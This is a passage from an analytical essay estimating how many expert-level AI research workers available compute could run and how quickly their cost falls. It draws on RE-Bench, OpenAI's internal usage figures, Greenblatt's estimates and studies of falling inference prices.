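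$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times 10^{5}} = 2\times 10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

They allowed for a researcher-day taking ten times fewer or ten times more tokens, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The "at least millions" in their main text is the bottom of this range.

Chan and colleagues get a higher result than Epoch AI, although they start with about half as many tokens a day. Epoch AI's median implies 2.7 million tokens per researcher-day, more than five times the number Chan and colleagues use. Their number comes from agent tests published in 2024, before models routinely wrote out long chains of reasoning. If each worker used tokens at GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, 10^13 tokens a day would be enough for 1.25 to 12.5 million workers.

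The estimate assumes that expert-level AI won't need far more compute to run than today's systems, and the factor of ten in either direction doesn't cover the chance that it will. If matching an expert took a thousand times as many tokens, or 5 × 10^8 a day, the same fleet could do the work of 20,000 researchers, which happens to match Greenblatt's number.

### Eight hours on RE-Bench

The figure of 5 × 10^5 comes from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research problems that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues gave to agents and human experts. One problem is to make a program for AI chips run faster. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes the averages. In each eight-hour run, the agents read about 29 million tokens, wrote about 499,000 and cost about $123. The experts received about $1,855 on average.

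The agents cost a fifteenth as much as the experts, but they didn't do equal work. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts if both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found early improvements quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

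The agents' token use therefore doesn't show how many tokens it takes to match an expert. They wrote 499,000 tokens because the run lasted eight hours and they averaged 17 tokens a second. An agent that spent all eight hours on a dead end could have used just as many. Measuring the tokens needed to match an expert would require letting the agent continue until its score equalled the expert's. On a two-hour problem, this would often have taken less than two hours. On a 32-hour problem, the agent might have needed many times more tokens, or might never have matched the expert if its score had stopped rising.

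METR's software tasks avoid part of this difficulty because an agent either completes a task or fails. The 0.8 to 8 million tokens in Epoch AI's calculation are therefore a better measure of finished work than the RE-Bench number, though they cover only the kinds of tasks that GPT-5 could complete.

Ordinary office use provides a rough check on the conversion. Epoch AI calculated that Meta's 85,000 employees each used around a million output tokens a day on average, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers could spend would buy about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that would equal the help of two full-time researchers for the average Meta employee and ten for an Apple engineer spending the full $300. These implausibly high figures suggest that the conversion overstates how much work AI does with those tokens.

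### Input, cached and output tokens

The RE-Bench agents read 58 tokens for every token they wrote. Before each step, an agent reads its instructions, the code and the results of its last step, and most of this is text it has already read. Dividing a developer's total token traffic by the output tokens in a researcher-day can therefore give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of almost 60.

Reading and writing tokens also make different demands on a chip. A model can process all of its input in parallel, so its reading speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It has to write one token at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory. The KV cache stores results already computed for the preceding text, so the model doesn't have to reprocess that text at every step. API providers charge less for input that they can serve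 from a cache.

The discount for cached input tokens makes agents much cheaper to run. Claude Opus 4.7's list prices are $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million cached ones and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent with RE-Bench's token counts would cost $157 if every input token were new and $53 if 80% came from the cache. RE-Bench notes that better caching could have made its runs much cheaper.

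Long inputs also reduce how many tokens a fleet of chips can produce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* models how fast the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, could run Kimi K2.6, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. With 8,000 input tokens for each 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI estimated that the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. The estimate fell to 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens and to 500 million with 128,000.

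OpenAI's estimated 10^13 tokens a day is based partly on the volume of ordinary chat. If the same chips served agents with RE-Bench's ratio, which lies between the two longer settings, output might fall by a factor of 3 to 40. Chan and colleagues' 20 million would then fall to between 500,000 and 6 million. The drop is probably towards the smaller end of that range, because Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, while a real agent can reuse its cache from one step to the next.

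Hardware makers have been improving chips for agentic inference. By Epoch AI's measure, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so the number of agents that a fleet measured in H100-equivalents can support can grow faster than its FLOP/s.

### Failed runs and human help

Cost figures often cover only the runs that worked. Milkweed cites METR's finding that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost for the same task. The owner of the agents pays for the failures too. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and somebody spends $v$ on checking each result, the expected cost of one success is

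$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks that the company's own researchers delegate to them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Suppose a run on one of these longer tasks costs $50 and an engineer paid $144 an hour needs half an hour to check it. At October's success rate, each success then costs about $350, including $205 for the engineer's time, whereas an estimate based only on successful runs would give $50.

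The formula assumes that each new attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the last. This overstates the chance of success if an agent keeps failing at the same things. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Some tasks in the second group might fail however many times a company repeats them. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement.

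Human steering is harder to account for than failure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A 30-second intervention might stop an agent from spending the night on the wrong problem, so the time it takes is a poor measure of its value. Counting only tokens attributes the whole result to the agent. A TED-AI would have to supply the intervention itself, and the estimate should include any tokens it used to notice its own mistakes.

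### API prices and the cost of the chips

API prices include a profit margin, so an estimate of how many AI workers a developer could run should use the developer's own cost. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of the price of its GPT models as gross margin. If so, a researcher-day that costs $100 at list prices uses about $50 of computing.

Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers implies a wider gap between the list price of tokens and the cost of renting the chips that produce them. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, which the estimate uses, 2.7 million tokens cost $27, while renting 0.07 of an H100 for a day costs $3.30. A 50% margin explains a factor of two in this roughly eightfold gap. The rest presumably reflects how rough the inputs are, including the rental price of $2 an hour. The list price is still relevant inside OpenAI if customers would buy every token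 its chips can produce, because OpenAI then loses a sale for each token a researcher's agent uses.

Price per token is also a poor way to compare the cost of using different models. Analysts at SemiAnalysis argue for comparing cost per task instead, because Anthropic's Mythos may cost five times as much per token as its Opus models but make up much of the difference by solving a problem in fewer tokens.

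In *Compute as People*, Milkweed informally estimates that $80 of API spending is equivalent to 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 per hour. Amazon's cloud service charged twice that for an hour on an H100, so an hour of expert work needs half an H100-hour, on tasks that models can already do. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so AI could have supplied 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that the chips could replace about 1% of them. This doesn't account for chips running 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. With that adjustment, the chips could replace 34 million full-time workers, or more than 3%.

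The 13 hours seem odd because the RE-Bench experts worked for eight. The figure may come from dividing the $1,855 that an expert received by $143.61, which METR used elsewhere as a Google engineer's hourly pay. Dividing RE-Bench's own $123 by eight hours gives $15 per hour of labour, enough to rent an H100 for 1.3 hours at Amazon's price or nearly 8 hours at $2 an hour. Estimates from the same benchmark can therefore range from half an H100-hour to about eight per hour of labour, depending on the number of hours and the H100 price used.

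### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI's reports on its own staff avoid some of these problems because they record how much AI people at a leading developer use for real work. OpenAI values this usage at API prices.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | not given |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
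| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The March figure is from the investor Tunguz, and the September figures are from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI published the rest. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI also measures how long agents run, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The 40-fold rise in spending since March should be compared with the growth in agent hours over the same five months. Tunguz instead compares it with "three times the work-hours", which is the ratio at a single date, and finds a poor bargain. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was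 running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. That is about eight per human workday in a five-day week, or 2.6 times August's ratio, while the median researcher's spending rose fourfold. An hour of agent time has probably become more expensive, though the spending figure is a median and the hours figure is an average.

The price of an agent-workday has to be calculated from average spending, which is well above the $600 median because a few people account for much of the total. In August the top tenth of researchers spent at least $7,000 each and the next four-tenths at least $600, so the average was at least $940. If that average and the 3.1 agent-workdays both refer to working days, an agent-workday cost at least $300 at list prices, more than twice the price of an eight-hour run on RE-Bench.

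None of this measures how much human work an agent-workday replaces, because an agent that runs all day and gets stuck adds as much to the ratio as one that finishes its task. An OpenAI survey of its staff does bear on replacement. It asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says there were 101 respondents.

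Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them. The agents then add two-thirds of a person's work to each remaining researcher. If those researchers spend $2,400 a day, the agents cost

$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{2/3} = \$3{,}600$$

for each researcher-day they add, or $900,000 over a year of 250 working days. The other estimates look very different on the same scale. Those in the first three rows below price output tokens at $10 per million and leave out the cost of reading.

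| Source of the estimate | AI use that stands for one researcher-day | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thinking speed only | 240,000 output tokens | $2.40 |
| Chan and colleagues | 500,000 output tokens | $5 |
| Epoch AI, combined estimate | 2.7 million output tokens | $27 |
| Milkweed | 4 H100-hours | $49 |
| One RE-Bench run | 499,000 output and 29 million input tokens | $123 |
| OpenAI's staff survey | what a researcher's agents used in October | $3,600 |

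The $3,600 is a crude estimate. It overstates what the work requires if researchers waste tokens, which seems likely when they don't pay for them. It is too low if respondents imagined losing their least useful colleagues, because the agents would then be making up for less than 40% of the team's work. People may also misjudge what they would miss. In another internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. That is consistent with $2,400 a day buying roughly as much help as one person provides.

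The survey values agents as help for researchers who still choose the projects, notice the errors and decide which results to trust. Without those people, the agents wouldn't go on doing 40% of the work, because much of what they produce is useful only after somebody has asked for the right thing. The pre-training researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, though some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cost of fully replacing a researcher would have to include AI that does the human part of the job as well, and that can't be estimated from the tokens agents use while people are still doing it.

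## What the first expert-level systems may cost, and how fast the cost falls

To take over the human part of research, AI would have to do harder tasks than today's agents can. Developers can often get a model to do harder tasks by letting it use more compute on each one, which is called inference scaling. The model may reason for longer, make many attempts from which a checker picks the best, or split the problem among several agents. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of the model's scores on a mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Toby Ord read the chart as showing that 100 times as much compute raised o1's score from around 20% to around 80%.

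On that reading, each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 percentage points to the score. If a problem cost $1 at a score of 20%, it would cost $10 at 50% and $100 at 80%. A developer whose best model falls slightly short of expert standard may therefore be able to close the gap by paying ten or a hundred times as much per task. It would have a TED-AI sooner than if it waited for a better model, but the system would be expensive to run. The estimates of millions of copies don't account for this, because they assume that AI does expert work at its ordinary running cost.

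Epoch AI points out that earlier models couldn't do many of METR's tasks, however long they ran. Developers made those tasks achievable with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Ord argues that this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If he is right, new abilities come with a higher cost each time the model does a task.

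### Greenblatt's 20,000

Greenblatt supposed that the first TED-AI would arrive in about three years, near the end of 2027, and would cost ten times as much as a human expert for the same work. He called the calculation low-effort:

$$\frac{\$15\text{ million of compute an hour}}{\$300\text{ an hour}\times 10}\times 4 = 20{,}000\text{ human-equivalents}$$

The $300 is what an hour of a top expert's work costs, or $600,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If the compute for an hour of expert work costs ten times as much, or $3,000, then $15 million an hour runs 5,000 copies at human speed. Because the copies run day and night, each counts as four full-time employees.

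The figure of $15 million an hour starts from OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024, which was about $5 billion, or $570,000 an hour. Greenblatt expected spending to triple each year, which multiplies it by 27 over three years. He got the threefold rate by taking the growth of total compute, 4 to 5 times a year, and dividing it by 1.5, the growth he attributed to better hardware. He checked this rate against Epoch AI estimates, which imply that spending grows 2.4 to 3.4 times a year. Those rates would give about 10,000 to 30,000 human-equivalents.

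Greenblatt assumed the factor of ten without a similar derivation, and one or a hundred would have illustrated his argument equally well. The table shows the result for each factor, using both his forecast of compute and the amount Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026.

| Cost of the AI relative to a human expert | Greenblatt's forecast: $15 million an hour | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026: $4.6 million an hour |
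|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200,000 | 61,000 |
| 10 times | 20,000 | 6,100 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 610 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. Greenblatt's spending forecast has held up well so far. It implied $45 billion for OpenAI in 2026, and Anthropic, then the smaller buyer, was close to that rate by the third quarter. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that pace it would reach $15 million an hour around the middle of 2027, a few months before his date.

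Counting chips gives a similar answer for OpenAI. Epoch AI converted the data-centre power capacity the company disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At $2 per H100-hour, these would cost $3.4 million an hour, enough to run 4,500 human-equivalents if each cost ten times as much as a human.

These counts assume that the company spends its entire compute budget on AI workers. A company that used four-fifths of its budget for training, experiments and customers would have 4,000 human-equivalents instead of Greenblatt's 20,000. His calculation also leaves out any rise in compute prices caused by demand for AI labour.

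The head count depends on the $3,000 of compute per hour of expert work, not on the ratio of that cost to human pay. Someone who thought a top researcher cost $3,000 an hour would describe the same system as costing no more than a human. At $2 per H100-hour, $3,000 rents 1,500 H100s for an hour. Each running copy would then use 1,500 times the compute in Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, which is entirely possible for a system that gets its quality from long reasoning and many parallel attempts.

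The nearest figure from actual use comes from OpenAI's staff survey, which implies that agents cost $3,600 for each researcher-day of work they added. At Greenblatt's rate of $300 an hour, eight hours of expert labour cost $2,400, so the agents cost about 1.5 times as much as the labour they added. This comparison uses list prices for the agents, which people were still directing.

### A few experts or many weaker workers

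Greenblatt noted that a company that could run 20,000 top experts might do better to run many weaker workers instead, or to spend less compute on each task to finish a sequence of tasks faster.

One commenter supposed that the best AI performance costs ten times as much as a human, while AI that meets a minimum human standard costs a hundredth as much as a human. An hour of the expert-level AI would then cost the same as 1,000 hours of the weaker one, and Greenblatt's compute would support either 20,000 experts or 20 million weaker workers. The commenter asked which tasks would benefit more from the experts and which from the larger number of weaker workers.

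Whether many mediocre AI workers can replace one excellent one probably depends on how easily a company can recognise a good result. A computer can time every attempt to make a program run faster, so a thousand mediocre programmers may well find something that one excellent programmer would miss. But when a company is deciding whether an idea deserves a month on its largest cluster, a thousand mediocre opinions may be worth less than one good one, because nobody can tell which of the thousand to believe. A sensible company would spend heavily on decisions like this and little on searches whose results are easy to check.

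The cost also depends on speed. The same commenter noted that a company can run a model slowly on cheap hardware, or pay more to spread the work over expensive chips and get the answer sooner. An AI that does expert work at a fifth of human speed may be adequate for reading old experiment logs, but it would delay a project in which each step depends on the one before.

The company may still get a lot of work from its AI if it runs few expert-level workers, since it would presumably choose weaker ones only if they accomplished more overall. But the estimates of millions of top researchers would then overstate what those workers can do.

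### What frontier performance costs

Nobody can yet buy a TED-AI, but cost figures exist for some tests at the edge of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them. Each model gets one attempt at each problem and must stop at $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

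Epoch AI had tested five models by September 2026, and only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved anything. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. Each result cost less than Greenblatt's figure of $300 for an hour of an expert's time.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different arrangements of agents, and solved three more problems. The 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and at most about $5,400 in total. All the attempts together, including the benchmark run, cost over $220,000, so more than 97% of the money went on attempts that failed. The average cost per problem solved was $44,000, enough to hire the $300-an-hour expert for nearly four weeks.

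The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, or $10,000 each. The additional $200,000 solved three more, at a marginal cost of about $67,000 each. These figures fit the pattern that each further gain in ability costs several times as much as the last, though Epoch AI says its extra attempts weren't systematic enough to measure inference scaling.

It is unclear how these costs compare with a mathematician's. No mathematician had solved the five problems, so the model did better on them than experts had. No amount spent in the experiment was enough to solve the other 63, so the cost of solving them is unknown. The costs also include translation into Lean, which can make a proof much longer. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI also calculated the spending from API prices, which include a profit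 margin.

The results were also soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind such results, including how much compute they use.

In the benchmark run's two successes, GPT-6 Astra cost about $15 per hour of working time. At ten times human cost, or $3,000 per hour of expert work, Greenblatt's system could run 200 agents at that rate to do what one expert does.

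His example was even more expensive. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on it at the highest setting, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025). If an expert took ten minutes per puzzle and was paid $50 for that time, o3 cost 60 times as much.

By March 2026 Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, verified that it scored 98% at $0.52 per task. The cost per task had fallen almost 6,000-fold in about 15 months.

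A fall like this on one famous benchmark probably overstates how much the cost of AI work fell in general. The puzzles follow a known format, so developers can generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them until it no longer has to reason at length. This training doesn't lower the cost of unfamiliar work. The o3 price also came from the far end of the inference-scaling curve, where a slightly higher score takes many times more compute, and even a modestly better model can save most of that compute. Epoch AI adds that distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere.

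AI companies will also have strong reasons to train models for AI research, so the cost of some parts of it may fall in the same way. Writing fast code for a chip is a good candidate. The cost of choosing a research direction is less likely to fall this way, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right, and a model can't quickly practise on thousands of such choices.

The first TED-AI could conceivably be cheap, contrary to the expectation that the first expert-level systems will be expensive. Redwood Research found that when models succeed at longer tasks, they don't cost a larger share of what a human would charge than when they succeed at shorter ones. It also capped AI spending at a fraction of human cost and measured the longest tasks models could complete at least half the time within the cap. Progress was just as fast with the cap as without it. On this evidence,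 AI has been reaching longer tasks at a small fraction of human cost.

Redwood acknowledges a strong selection effect in its analysis. Models pass far fewer of the long tasks, and the ones they pass are likely to be cheap. That is fine for measuring the frontier of what AI can do half the time, but a TED-AI also has to do the tasks that models now fail, and a few very expensive ones could make up most of its cost. Redwood's finding is therefore good evidence that many expert tasks will be cheap, but much weaker evidence about the cost of the whole job.

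### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the FAR.AI site, describes two trends in tension. A reasoning model does better the more someone spends on running it, but the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. The speed of that fall determines how long expert-level AI would stay scarce. Researchers disagree widely about it, partly because they measure different things.

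The fastest estimated declines are in the price per token. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching various milestones on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rates across all the milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines all came in the most recent year, and Epoch AI thought it less clear that those would persist.

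Prices per token can mislead here too. In one comparison by Epoch AI, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. The total cost fell about threefold, even though GPT-5.2's tokens must have been nearly three times as expensive. For older reasoning models, the price per token often understates the cost, because they had low prices per token but used a great many tokens.

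Gundlach and colleagues avoided this by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, from the tokens each model used and the prices archived between April 2024 and November 2025, and then estimating how the cost of a given score changed over time. They kept only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning that no earlier model had scored higher for less money. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test and the closest of the three to AI research, was 4.7. It is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. They summarise the overall fall as a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

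Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The paper uses an example to explain how both can be true. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs 10 times as much as before. The pattern is clearest on GPQA, where roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending. The finding is also consistent with Redwood's. Redwood compared AI and human costs on tasks that grew longer, so the human cost grew too, whereas the GPQA questions stayed the same and a human would have charged no more to answer them.

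The rate of decline also depended on the level of performance. Models in the highest band of GPQA scores became 31 times cheaper each year, and those in the lowest band only 1.7 times cheaper. Greenblatt expected something like this, because he thought a system that reached expert level by using a lot of inference would be inefficient, so its cost would fall unusually fast.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI later extended the approach to include different reasoning settings and token budgets, and estimated that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's earlier rough range was 5- to 10-fold a year, which it illustrated with a task that AI could at first do only for $50,000. At 10-fold a year, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

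Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower fall. Zhu combined posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks, and found that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At that rate, a dollar buys 1.7 times as much after a year. From January to July 2026, this price didn't fall at all.

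Most of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, as a statistical agency would want, whereas the other studies track the cheapest model that reaches a given level. Even the cheapest listings in Zhu's data fell in price by 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required, which is slower than the other studies found. But an AI company would run the cheapest model that was good enough to do a researcher's work, so the other studies suit this question better. The company would also pay its own running costs rather than the market price. If chips are scarce and customers plentiful, developers can hold prices steady while a task becomes cheaper to run, so flat prices in early 2026 don't show that efficiency stopped improving.

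Zhu's check on the benchmarks raises a problem for all of these studies. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones and could check nine of them. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the distances between them. In the version that takes the capability scores at face value, the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%. Newer models may therefore be less far ahead than their scores suggest, and some of the apparent fall in the price of ability may be a fall in the price of passing particular tests.

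In the paper's first version, from August 2026, Zhu also reported a result for the price per completed task, but withdrew it in the November revision. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. The revised per-task estimates differ on whether the price rose or fell, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

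### Software, hardware and profit margins

A falling price can come from better software, cheaper chips or a smaller profit margin. Only software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. To separate the three, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and host. Competition should keep the price of running such a model close to its cost, so they attributed the difference between the fall for all models and the fall for open-weight ones to shrinking margins. They then divided out a 30% yearly fall in the cost of hardware and attributed the rest to software. For GPQA the division is

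$$5.3 \approx \underbrace{1.15}_{\text{margins}}\times\underbrace{1.43}_{\text{hardware}}\times\underbrace{3.2}_{\text{software}}$$

For AIME, the same steps give 2.5 for margins, 1.43 for hardware and 3.3 for software. The totals for the two benchmarks differ by a factor of two, but their software figures are close, so the software estimate of about 3 a year is more believable than either total. Software here includes distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs.

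The estimate is still loose, with a 90% interval for GPQA of 1.5 to 6.8. If the calculation includes every open-weight model and not just those on the frontier, the software factor for GPQA is 0.85, which means no improvement. Some of the apparent fall in margins could also be better software that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps private. On the other hand, a hardware index that counts mainly arithmetic may understate hardware gains by missing improvements in memory, which matter a great deal for agents. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference grew 1.8 times as much in a year as raw compute, which suggests that hardware accounts for a larger share of the gains in such work.

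Greenblatt's own rate doesn't separate these causes. He compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, which was about 100 times cheaper, perhaps equally capable overall and roughly 1.5 years newer. That is a fall in cost of about 20-fold a year. He admitted that he had picked a striking case and that it probably included some easy gains. But he expected AI to be accelerating research by the time a TED-AI existed, and he thought this would more than compensate. He gave 50-fold a year as an example of the rate that might follow.

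### From 20,000 to 2 million

If the number of human-equivalents that a fixed amount of compute can run grows by a factor of $r$ each year, it takes $\ln 100/\ln r$ years to grow a hundredfold. The slowest rate in the table is close to the pooled estimate of software progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Yearly gain | Time from 20,000 to 2 million | Where the rate comes from |
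|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5.0 years | Pooled estimate of software progress |
| 3.2 times | 3.9 years | Gundlach and colleagues, software only |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | Gundlach and colleagues, upper end for prices |
| 13 times | 1.8 years | Emberson and Roodman, cost of a given performance |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | Greenblatt, GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | Greenblatt, with AI speeding up research |

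Only the first two rates measure software alone. The middle rows also include cheaper chips and lower profit margins, which wouldn't reduce costs for a company running its own models on fixed hardware. Those rows would apply to such a company if software progress alone became that fast, which is roughly what Greenblatt expects once AI does much of the research.

A growing company would reach a head count of 2 million sooner than the first two rows suggest. If each year software improves 3.2-fold, spending triples, and a dollar buys 1.43 times as much hardware, the head count grows almost 14-fold a year and reaches 2 million in about 1.8 years. Most of that growth comes from buying chips, and the compute needed per researcher falls only as fast as software improves.

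The commenter who compared experts with weaker workers also asked how long the scarcity would last. If faster research brought a huge drop in costs after only three months, the strategic outcome would be much the same as if millions of expert-level AIs had been available from the start. Greenblatt agreed that three months or less was plausible. That is hard to reconcile with his own arithmetic, in which a year of 50-fold progress turns 20,000 human-equivalents into a million. At that rate, three months would give only about 53,000. Even if costs fell as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-1, a hundredfold drop would take about eight months. For the scarcity to end in three months, AI would have to speed up its own improvement enormously, or the first system would have to be so wasteful that engineers could remove most of the cost almost at once.

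Greenblatt replied that even a short period of scarcity could matter. By the time a company could run expert-level AI in large numbers, it might be able to run substantially superhuman systems for what the expert-level ones had cost at first. If the cost of expert work fell from $3,000 an hour to $30, the company could run 100 times as many experts for the same money, or it could keep spending $3,000 an hour per system and run more capable ones. The older estimates assumed that millions of human-level workers would arrive before superhuman ones, but Greenblatt expected a smaller number of superhuman systems to be available by the time the millions arrived, and he thought these could pose additional risks.

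His reply holds only if inference scaling keeps working beyond the level of the best experts. GPT-6 Astra has solved problems that mathematicians had left open, which is a hint that scaling can do this in mathematics, where a computer can check every proof. There is no comparable evidence yet for the parts of AI research that lack such a check.

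## From the number of AI researchers to research done

A head count measures how much labour AI could supply. The amount of research completed also depends on how fast each worker thinks, how good its ideas are, how often workers duplicate each other's work and how many chips remain for experiments. A company with 2,000 researchers that gained a million human-equivalents would have about 500 times as much labour. Its research might go more than a hundred times faster or hardly any faster, depending on these four factors.

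### Speed

The million comes from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published in June 2025. In it, Greenblatt guesses that when AI first fully automates AI research, a company could run 20,000 instances at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher:

$$20{,}000 \times 50 = 1{,}000{,}000\ \text{human-equivalents}$$

His earlier calculation also used the figure 20,000, but there it already counted human-equivalents, so the new workforce is 50 times as large. The milestone is also probably lower than TED-AI.

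He gets the factor of 50 by multiplying four guesses and rounding down from 60: 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the compute per step or giving some work to a cheaper, faster model. The 3 already includes nights and weekends, so multiplying the million by 4.2 would count them twice.

One worker at 50 times human speed can do whatever 50 ordinary workers could do at their desks, by taking their jobs one after another. The 50 can't always match the fast worker, because some steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a project takes 100 days of one person's work and 20 of those days must happen in sequence. Fifty people need at least 20 + 80/50 = 21.6 days, while the fast worker needs two. The fast worker also spends no time briefing colleagues.

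But thinking faster doesn't make an experiment run faster. A researcher who spends half the time thinking and half waiting for training runs would get through projects only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/50} \approx 2$$

times as quickly at 50 times the thinking speed. In practice the researcher would reorganise the work, perhaps by running smaller experiments or keeping several going at once. That is harder with the largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. A worker at 50 times human speed could do over 12 years' worth of thinking during one of them.

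### Quality

Greenblatt measures improvement after full automation in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. He guesses that each tenfold increase gives 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. Going from the thousandth-best software engineer to the hundredth-best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For an AI that is already better than everyone, a further tenfold improvement is like going from the best engineer on one Earth to the best on ten Earths.

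A head count includes only the first two of these gains, which multiply to 3.75. His median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation. At his exchange rates, the company would then have 20 million instances running at 200 times human speed, or four billion human-equivalents, which excludes the improvement in quality.

He prefers to measure quality in standard deviations, and puts the gain at about 1.2 per tenfold increase in effective compute. He warns that this figure looks more precise than it is and says his real view is "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". His main evidence is exam results. He converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's percentile scores into standard deviations among human test-takers. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He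 thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain per tenfold increase is between 0.8 and 1.2.

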